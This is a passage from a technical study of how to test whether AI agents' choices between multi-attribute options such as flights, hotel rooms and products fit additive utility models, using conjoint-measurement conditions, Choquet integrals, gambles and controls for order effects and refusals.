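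The 240 choices could be used to test whether the model's preferences add up. If each attribute level has its own value, there are eleven unknowns, and a linear programme can determine whether any set of values reproduces all the choices. Reusens and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so an analyst could first exclude the pairs in which the model's answer depended on the order. They also collected ten answers in each order at a temperature of 0.7, which would help to distinguish stable violations from chance.

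Random pairing is an inefficient way to find a particular interaction. Testing independence means posing the same trade-off twice and changing only what the two rooms have in common, but 240 random pairs can be expected to include only about half a dozen such matches. A better design would measure how much more a refundable room can cost before the model switches to a non-refundable one, first with club access in both rooms and then with it in neither.

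Willingness to pay calculated from a fitted formula can't replace these switching points. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated value for club access was HK$1,874 a night, but no two rooms in the study differed by more than HK$1,600, so the estimate relies on the formula holding for price differences larger than any it tested. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. Its weight on price had probably fallen close to zero, and dividing by such a small weight produces a very large estimate.

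The wording of a level also affects its value. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails cut Llama's estimate for club access to HK$864. Adding a few sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled Gemini's value for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. A test of independence must therefore describe each level in the same words throughout. If the refund terms were described in two sentences for rooms with club access and one for rooms without it, the results could show an interaction that came only from the wording.

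### Rules that put one attribute first

When a prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices depended only on price, which is compatible with additivity on a finite list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* proposes a hierarchy for shopping agents, with ratings first, prices second and nudges third. Nudges are lines of text such as "This product is a best seller!"

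If agents followed the hierarchy strictly, a nudge would matter only when rating and price were both tied. But in one set of trials where the ratings matched and the prices differed, a nudge still raised GPT-4.1's probability of choosing a product by 41.8 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 43.8, so these two models weigh nudges against prices. Llama 4 Maverick came much closer to the strict rule, with a price effect of 93.2 points and a nudge effect of only 2.4. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the agents' written reasoning, and they acknowledge that the full hierarchy was hard to see in it.

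The study's statistical model allows the effects of price, rating, nudge and position to interact, but it measures effects on the probability of a choice, which can interact even when the underlying values add. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a product go up by 1 if it is the cheaper one and down by 1 if it is the more expensive one. With equal ratings, being cheaper raises the probability from 27% to 73%, a difference of 46 points. If the product also has a better rating that adds 3 to the log-odds, being cheaper raises the probability from 88% to 98%, a difference of only 10 points. The regression would show a strong interaction between price and rating, although their contributions to the log-odds simply add. A logit version of the regression gave similar average effects, but we can't tell from average effects whether the interactions vanish on the log-odds scale.

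Another of the study's findings could be more damaging to additivity. Once a product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts made little difference to how often the agents chose it. An agent might therefore respond to which product is cheaper and ignore by how much. Imagine one that gives a product 3 points for the higher rating, 2 for the lower price and 2 for a nudge, and compares these products two at a time:

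| Product | Price | Rating | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 70% | yes |
| B | $25 | 90% | no |
| C | $15 | 80% | no |

A beats B by 4 points to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. The agent's preferences form a cycle, so they can't be additive.

The flat response to price could have a less drastic explanation. For example, if position or brand determines a fixed share of the choices, even a huge discount can't raise the rate at which the discounted option is chosen above a certain level. Offering all three pairs from sets like this one would help distinguish the explanations.

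### Imitating people's trade-offs

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between profiles whose attributes vary at random. Political scientists use the method to study how voters weigh the features of candidates or policies. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published experiments with five language models in place of the human respondents. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and, where the records allowed, the same profiles to choose from.

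In all 13 versions of the experiments, all five models reproduced how often people chose each level of each attribute closely enough to meet the researchers' thresholds. They did much worse on complete profiles. In three of the six studies, every model's distribution of chosen combinations differed significantly from the human one. In the studies where the researchers could check, no model matched individual respondents' choices well enough to pass.

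Two groups' choices can match on each attribute separately and still combine the attributes very differently. Suppose that in each group, half of the chosen flights are cheap and half are refundable. In the first group, the cheap flights may be exactly the refundable ones, while in the second, no cheap flight is refundable. A booking agent that matched its users only on each attribute separately could therefore buy as many refundable tickets as they would, but for different trips.

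These results don't show what the models would choose when not imitating people. They also don't show that the models or the people have non-additive preferences, since two groups with additive preferences but different weights would also choose different combinations. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model combined attributes as people do, since Hung and colleagues note that their test may miss real differences when there are far more possible profiles than choices. The published results may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the agreement look better than it is.

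The standard summary of a conjoint experiment is the average effect of changing one attribute across all levels of the others. This average can completely hide an interaction. For the diner who wants red wine with beef and white with fish, changing the wine from white to red has an average effect of zero if the two dishes are equally common.

Hung and colleagues also calculated effects within subgroups, some defined by the level of another attribute. The models matched people less well on these effects than on the overall averages. The same calculation could help to study a model's own preferences if the experimenter left out the demographic details. But the effects are differences in choice rates, so they have the same limitation as those in the shopping study.

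## What violations reveal about interactions between attributes

Interactions between attributes are a common cause of non-additive choices, but an agent's preferences can lack an additive representation even when the attributes don't interact. A fitted formula can also contain an interaction term when the underlying preferences are additive. The table shows which conclusion each pattern supports if the answers are stable enough to trust.

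| Pattern in the choices | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Majority choices form cycles | No utility function of any kind; the cause may or may not be an interaction |
| Restricted solvability fails and the other conditions hold | A gap between levels, a threshold or an absolute priority |
| Independence fails | The preference between some levels depends on the level of another attribute |
| Independence holds, but double cancellation or a longer cancellation condition fails | An interaction that no rescaling of total utility removes |
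| Every cancellation condition holds, but a regression finds an interaction | An interaction that rescaling removes |

The three causes of a solvability failure look different when the tester changes the target. Suppose the tester varies the price of an eight-hour flight and compares it in turn with $300 flights that last nine, ten and fifteen hours. The agent with U = −price/50 − hours switches at $350, $400 and $650. An agent that gives price absolute priority switches at $300 every time. An agent with a fixed penalty above $500 switches at exactly $500 for several different targets. If the fares on sale are too far apart, adding a fare between them can produce a match.

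The flight's duration does not change what a dollar is worth in any of these cases. Absolute priority over continuous fares rules out an additive representation even though there is no interaction. But a solvability failure can also occur alongside an interaction, as it did for the agent whose price cap depended on the length of the flight, so the tester still has to test independence.

### Finding which attributes interact

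With three attributes, the tester can often locate an interaction by checking whether the trade-off between each pair depends on the third. Suppose an agent minimises the fare plus an hourly cost for travel time of $50 on non-refundable tickets and $20 on refundable ones. Its trade-off between fare and travel time then depends on whether the ticket is refundable.

- Trade-offs between fare and duration depend on refundability, because saving an hour is worth either $50 or $20.
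- Trade-offs between fare and refundability depend on duration, because a refundable ticket is worth an extra $60 on a two-hour flight and $300 on a ten-hour one.
- Trade-offs between duration and refundability do not depend on the fare. A refundable five-hour flight ties with a non-refundable two-hour flight at any shared fare.

Duration and refundability interact, but they are also the only pair that passes the test. The fare adds separately to the joint utility of the other two, so changing it doesn't affect how the system trades duration against refundability.

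If all three pairs fail, there may be more than one interaction. It would be surprising if exactly one failed, because of a theorem the economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968. If two overlapping groups of attributes are each independent of the rest, then their overlap and the remaining part of each group contribute additively. With three attributes, this means that if two pairs pass, all three attributes contribute additively and the third pair should pass too. The theorem assumes that preferences are continuous, that the levels of each attribute have no gaps, and that each attribute matters whatever the levels of the others. A single failing pair suggests either an error in the answers or an attribute with too few levels.

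Gorman's theorem also reduces the number of attribute groups the tester has to check. For four finely graded attributes, such as fare, duration, baggage and legroom, it is enough to check the pairs fare–duration, duration–baggage and baggage–legroom.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Suppose two attributes each have a poor level and a good level, and a fitted utility gives the four outcomes these values:

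| | Second attribute poor | Second attribute good |
|---|---|---|
| First attribute poor | 1 | 2 |
| First attribute good | 2 | 4 |

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 when two attributes are both poor, 2 when only one is good, and 4 when both are good. Improving the first attribute adds 1 when the second is poor and 2 when it is good. A regression on these values has an interaction term of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which will be statistically significant with enough data. But taking logarithms to base 2 turns the values into 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each improvement then adds 1. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, so the agent's choices fit a sum of separate utilities. A significant interaction term therefore does not refute additivity.

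The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised this problem for experiments that measure how often people give a response. In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), he argued that response rates are interesting only as evidence about something underlying them, and that conclusions about interactions depend on how the rates relate to it. Choice rates from language models have the same problem.

Changing the scale can also create an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14.

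In a 2 × 2 table, an interaction remains after every increasing transformation of the outcome scale if improving one attribute makes the outcome better at one level of the other attribute and worse at the other level. Such a reversal violates independence. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant 2 × 2 interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found only four of this kind.

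An interaction is classed as borderline if improving one attribute has an effect at one level of the other attribute and exactly none at another. In theory no transformation can remove such an interaction, because two equal values stay equal when transformed. In practice the tester has to establish that the effect is exactly zero, and a non-significant result doesn't do that. Suppose refundability has no visible effect on a system's choices when one flight is $400 cheaper. The system may already be choosing the cheaper flight nearly 100% of the time, which leaves too little room for an effect to show.

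In larger tables, checking for reversals is not enough to show that preferences split into separate utilities. The agent that ranked flights by xy + xʸ never reversed its ranking on either attribute, but no transformation of that total can turn it into a function of x plus a function of y.

Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, notes that the most a consumer would pay for each bundle of goods can be treated as a numerical scale or used only to rank the bundles. If the dollar amounts fit a sum of separate utilities, the ranking does too, but the ranking can fit a sum even when the amounts don't.

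For example, suppose the four values in the table are the most that each of two agents would pay, in hundreds of dollars. The first agent ranks options by value minus fare, and the second by value divided by fare. If the fare counts as a third attribute, only the second agent's preferences are additive, because taking logarithms turns its rule into a sum. To tell the agents apart, the tester can start from a $100 fare and ask how much more each would pay to improve the first attribute. The first agent would pay $100 more if the second attribute is poor and $200 more if it is good. The second agent would pay $100 more in both cases.

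*The monotonic linear model* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable, which its abstract describes as the first of its kind. Transforming the data and then running an ordinary test for interactions is unsafe, because a flexible transformation can absorb part of a real interaction and the ordinary test does not allow for this. Birnbaum (1982) criticised a proposal to fit a separate transformation to each replicate of an experiment and then run an analysis of variance as though nothing had been fitted.

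### Products and other rules

If an agent's preferences aren't additive, another simple rule may describe them. Tversky extended conjoint measurement to any rule that combines the attributes' values by addition, subtraction and multiplication. In 1971, David Krantz and Tversky published tests for telling four such rules apart. The table gives these rules for three attributes with values a, p and u. It also shows which pairs of attributes have trade-offs that don't depend on the third attribute when all the values are positive.

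| Rule | Formula | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + p + u | All three |
| Multiplicative | a × p × u | All three |
| Distributive | (a + p) × u | a and p |
| Dual-distributive | a × p + u | a and p |

When all values are positive, choices can't distinguish an additive rule from a multiplicative one, but they can when some values are zero or negative. Suppose an agent values a holiday at the number of days times the daily enjoyment. It wants more days at a pleasant hotel and fewer at an unpleasant one, and it doesn't care how long it stays at a hotel with zero enjoyment. This reversal violates independence, so the agent's preferences are not additive. A tester who sees a preference vanish at one level of another attribute and reverse beyond it should therefore try a multiplicative rule.

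The agent with an hourly cost follows a dual-distributive rule, in which it multiplies the hours by the hourly cost and adds the fare. An agent that multiplies the hours by the sum of seat discomfort and noise follows a distributive rule. In each case only one pair of attributes passes the independence tests, so the tests show where the interaction is but not what form it takes.

To distinguish the two forms, Krantz and Tversky used longer cancellation conditions. One of them, distributive cancellation, requires that if

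(a, p, u) ≽ (c, r, v),
(b, q, u) ≽ (d, s, v) and
(d, r, v) ≽ (b, p, u),

then (a, q, u) ≽ (c, s, v).

Under the distributive rule, adding the three inequalities gives

u(a + p) + u(b + q) + v(d + r) ≥ v(c + r) + v(d + s) + u(b + p),

and cancelling the repeated terms leaves u(a + q) ≥ v(c + s), as required. An agent that follows the dual-distributive rule can violate the condition. Let a, b, c and d be 1, 3, 1 and 2, let p, q, r and s be 1, 2, 2 and 3.5, and let u be 1 and v be 0. The first three comparisons are then ties, at 2, 7 and 4. The fourth should favour (a, q, u) or be a tie, but the totals are 3 and 3.5.

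The tester has to vary all three attributes to use such conditions. Tversky shows why with two psychological theories of performance. In Clark Hull's theory, performance depends on the product of learning, drive and incentive, while in Kenneth Spence's it depends on learning multiplied by the sum of drive and incentive. If any one factor stays fixed, the two theories make the same predictions about which situations produce better performance.

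A tester could instead fit each rule to the choices and keep the one that predicts best. *Conjoint Analysis*, which compares ways to choose between additive and distributive utility functions, found that axiom tests and measures of fit often gave conflicting results. It recommends using both, because axiom tests are good at rejecting the wrong rule.

### Grouping attributes and describing them differently

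The tester doesn't need to know the form of an interaction to predict choices. If only duration and refundability interact, the agent's utility can be

U = v(fare) + g(duration, refundability),

where g gives a separate value to every combination of the two. For the earlier agent that would pay an extra $80 for refundability on a two-hour flight and $200 on a ten-hour one, suppose an hour on a non-refundable flight costs $50 and v is minus the fare. Then g is −100 and −20 for the two-hour flights and −500 and −300 for the ten-hour flights, with the refundable value second in each case. To test the grouping, the tester can treat these four combinations as levels of a single attribute and check double cancellation between that attribute and the fare.

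Groups can also overlap. Under generalised additive independence, the utility might be

U = g₁(fare, duration) + g₂(duration, refundability).

With four levels on each attribute, and ignoring the choice of unit, an additive utility has 9 free values, this one has 27 and an unrestricted table has 63, so the tester still has fewer values to estimate than with the table. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, uses this form of independence to build utility functions from incomplete statements of preference, for example that saving an hour of travel is worth $50. One intended use is a personal shopping agent that could start ranking laptops before its owner had said how much every feature mattered.

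Describing the options with different attributes may remove an interaction. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors hold that failures of independence almost always come from a poor choice of attributes. In their example, a diner prefers pizza to steak, but would rather have steak tomorrow if today's meal is pizza, and pizza tomorrow if today's meal is steak. This dependence could reflect a taste for variety, which the analyst could model as a separate attribute.

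Flights offer a similar case. Suppose an agent values a refundable ticket at 20% of the fare and an hour at $50. Its trade-off between fare and duration then depends on whether the ticket is refundable. If the tester replaces "refundable" with "amount refunded", the agent's utility becomes

U = −fare − 50 × hours + 0.2 × amount refunded,

which is additive. The new description also makes a prediction. A ticket that refunds exactly $100 should be worth an extra $20 at every fare, and the tester can check this by offering such tickets.

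Redescribing the options explains nothing without a prediction of this kind, because one could always call the whole flight a single attribute and say the interaction is gone. Treating variety as an attribute also creates a technical problem. The representation theorem covers every combination of levels, but variety depends on the two meals, so the tester can't change it while keeping both meals the same.

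### Trade-offs that depend on which score is lower

Some agents are additive within certain regions and not across them. The Choquet integral describes one such agent. For two scores x and y, and weights w₁ and w₂ between 0 and 1, it equals

y + w₁(x − y) when x ≥ y,
x + w₂(y − x) when y ≥ x.

The formula takes the lower score and adds the excess of the higher score, multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring attribute. The agent considers only the lower score if both weights are 0, and only the higher score if both are 1. If the weights add up to 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

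The agent that ranked flights by x + y + min{x, y} is a Choquet agent with both weights equal to ⅓, apart from a factor of 3. A point of comfort is worth two points of punctuality when comfort is the lower score, since the total is then 2x + y, but only half a point when comfort is the higher score and the total is x + 2y. The agent passes every cancellation test in which comfort is the lower score for all the flights, or the higher score for all of them. The comparisons that violated the Thomsen condition used flights of both kinds.

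Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, states conditions under which two attributes with unrelated levels have such a representation. Restricted solvability is one of them. Another concerns triple cancellation, which requires that if

(a, p) ≼ (b, q), (a, r) ≽ (b, s) and (c, p) ≽ (d, q),

then (c, r) ≽ (d, s).

An additive agent satisfies triple cancellation everywhere. For a Choquet agent, each outcome defines two regions, one containing the outcomes that are at least as good on the first attribute and no better on the second, and the other containing the reverse. The agent must satisfy triple cancellation within at least one of them. Timonin (2018), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, uses this idea to define interaction when there are more than two attributes. Two attributes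 interact if, at some outcome, triple cancellation fails in one of these regions. With n attributes there can be up to n! regions, one for each ranking of the attributes' values.

Timonin also replaces independence with a weaker condition that forbids only reversals of strict preference. This is needed to cover an agent that judges a flight only by the lower of its comfort and punctuality scores. Such an agent prefers extra comfort when comfort is the lower score, but is indifferent to it when comfort is the higher one. This is a borderline interaction in the sense of Wagenmakers and colleagues.

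Asking whether a flight is more comfortable than it is punctual can make sense for a Choquet agent, but not for an additive one. If the Choquet agent's weights lie strictly between 0 and 1 and don't add up to 1, its value scales for comfort and punctuality must share a zero and a unit, and the rate at which it trades one for the other changes exactly where the two values are equal.

The tester can look for this change by holding punctuality at 5, raising comfort from 1 to 9 and measuring at each step how much punctuality the agent would give up for a little more comfort. A sudden change at a comfort score of 5 doesn't prove that the attributes interact, because an additive agent's comfort curve may have a kink there. The tester can then repeat the test with punctuality at 7. If both scores are already on the agent's own scale, the kink moves to 7 for a Choquet agent and stays at 5 for the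 additive agent.

### Choices between gambles

An agent's choices between risky options reveal more than how it ranks the outcomes. If the agent maximises expected utility, the tester can only multiply its utility by a positive number or add a constant without changing the choices it implies, and so can't take logarithms to remove an interaction. For such choices, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives uses a stronger condition, additive independence. It requires the agent to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each level of each attribute the same probability, however the levels are combined.

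Let u₁ and u₂ score comfort and punctuality from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and suppose that

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂.

The first gamble below gives an equal chance of a flight that is best on both attributes and one that is worst on both. The second gives an equal chance of each of the two mixed flights, which are best on one attribute and worst on the other.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
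|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Best on both: 1 | Worst on both: 0 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | Best comfort, worst punctuality: 0.4 | Worst comfort, best punctuality: 0.3 | 0.35 |

Both gambles offer an even chance of the best comfort and an even chance of the best punctuality, so additive independence requires the agent to be indifferent between them. This agent prefers the matched gamble, so comfort and punctuality are complements for it, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. If the product term had a negative coefficient, the agent would prefer the mixed gamble, and the attributes would be substitutes.

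But the same agent is additive when it chooses between flights without risk. Multiplying u by 2.5 and adding 1 gives

1 + 2.5u = (1 + u₁)(1 + 0.75u₂),

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a sum of one term for comfort and one for punctuality. No test on certain flights could detect the interaction that the gambles reveal. One can also describe the agent as adding up the two logarithmic terms and then being risk-seeking about the total. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so a preference for the matched gamble doesn't by itself show that comfort makes punctuality more useful.

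To measure the strength of the interaction, the tester can change the odds in the matched gamble until the agent is indifferent. This agent is indifferent when the probability p of the best flight is 0.35. If the best flight has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the coefficient on the product is 1 − 2p, or 0.3 here.

The calculation assumes expected utility, which language models satisfy only approximately. A model might also favour the matched gamble because its description mentions an excellent flight. The tester can check for this with gambles over a single attribute. If the model's choices among these gambles don't fit expected utility, p doesn't measure an interaction.

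### Low prices as evidence of poor quality

Suppose a booking system prefers an $80 fare to a $120 fare on a well-known airline, but prefers the $120 fare on an airline it doesn't recognise. This violates independence between fare and airline. But the system may be treating the low fare as evidence that the unknown airline is unreliable. If reliability were listed as a third attribute, the system's preferences might be additive. Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 Nano preferred hotel rooms in the second-cheapest tenth to those in the cheapest, which could have a similar explanation.

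A follow-up experiment should keep price from serving as evidence of quality. In one version, every flight has the same stated punctuality record, safety rating and cancellation rate. In another, the system is told that the customer won a $40 discount in a random draw among passengers, so the lower fare is not evidence about the airline. If the system then prefers the lower fare on both airlines, the original reversal came from an inference about quality. If the reversal remains, an interaction becomes more likely.

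An interaction between the attributes becomes a more likely explanation only if the system uses the information added to rule out differences in quality. The tester can check this by changing one flight's stated punctuality from 90% to 60%. If the system's choices don't change, it may have ignored the added information in the original test too.

The source of the reversal matters less to someone who only wants to predict bookings from listings that show fare and airline, because a model with separate terms for fare and airline will fail on those listings whatever the source. But if the reversal comes from an inference about reliability, adding reliability to the listings will remove it.

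### Refusal rules

Suppose a model chooses between two sequences that start with the same task and end with writing either a poem or a story. It prefers the poem when the first task is harmless, but refuses to choose when the first task is to design a virus. If the tester counts each refusal as half a choice for each sequence, the poem and the story will appear to tie, as though the first task had removed the model's preference for the poem.

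Recording refusals separately avoids this false tie. The follow-up replaces the harmful task with tasks that the model dislikes but will perform, such as copying out long tables. If the preference for the poem returns, the refusal rule produced the apparent interaction. If the model performs the disliked tasks and still shows no preference between the poem and the story, its dislike of the first task may actually be making the second matter less to it. The model will usually dislike these tasks less than the harmful one, so the tester should use several and see whether the preference weakens as they get worse.

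A ban on a single airline is compatible with additivity, like the earlier penalty on fares above $500, but a rule triggered by a combination of levels is not. For example, an agent told to avoid non-refundable fares above $500 will show a genuine interaction in its bookings. Repeating the test without the instruction shows whether the interaction comes from the model or from the company's policy. Which result matters depends on whether the tester wants to know about the model or about the agent as deployed.

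### Order effects

Suppose a system prefers the shorter of two flights by 0.4 in log-odds, whether or not the tickets are refundable, and prefers whichever option is listed first by 1. It then chooses the shorter flight 80% of the time when that flight is listed first and 35% when it is listed second. If the questions about non-refundable tickets always list the shorter flight first and those about refundable tickets always list it second, the system will usually choose the shorter flight in the non-refundable questions and the longer one in the refundable questions, so independence appears to fail.

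In the follow-up, the tester asks the question in both orders at both refund levels, which makes four versions. A real interaction would leave a difference between the levels after correcting for order. In this example the corrected preference is 0.4 at both levels, so there is no interaction. The tester should correct for order separately at each level, because the bias may be stronger at one than at the other.

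The order of the attributes can matter too. If the refund terms take up three lines and push the fare to the bottom of the description, the system may give the fare less weight. Randomising the attribute order and keeping every description the same length will show whether the layout caused the change.

### Mixtures of additive orderings

Chawla and colleagues found evidence of several latent orderings, so a mixture of them could plausibly explain some violations of double cancellation. But a mixture with fixed proportions can't explain a well-established violation of independence. Each ordering ranks two options the same way before and after a change in a level they share, so the overall choice rate stays the same.

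The shared level may change the mixture itself. For example, refundable tickets may suggest a business trip and lead a model to apply a business traveller's priorities more often. Stating the purpose of the trip in every prompt tests this. If the reversal disappears, the model was using the refund terms as a clue about the traveller.

For double cancellation, the choice rates alone can sometimes rule out a mixture of additive orderings. In the three earlier questions on the 3 × 3 grid, choosing option 1 in Q1 and Q2 and option 2 in Q3 is a violation. Any additive ordering can give at most two of these three answers, so in a mixture of such orderings, the rates of the three answers can't add up to more than 2. This limit also holds if each ordering's choices are noisy and follow a logistic curve.

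If the rates are 80%, 78% and 75%, they add up to 2.33. With 100 independent answers to each question, this is about 4.6 standard errors above the limit of 2, so a fixed mixture is a very poor explanation. The earlier counts of 65, 63 and 54 out of 100 give rates that add up to 1.82, so a mixture could easily have produced them.

When the total is below 2, the tester can ask all three questions in a single prompt, which makes it more likely that one ranking determines all three answers. With the earlier mixture of three rankings in equal shares, a third of the sets of three answers violate double cancellation if the system answers the questions in separate conversations, but none do if one ranking determines all three answers each time. A system with a single non-additive ranking would produce violations in both designs.

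Asking the questions together may also encourage a model to make its answers consistent, which could hide a real interaction. The tester should therefore run the same prompt on a model trained to have a known interaction. If that model's violations also disappear, the combined prompt can't distinguish a mixture from an interaction.
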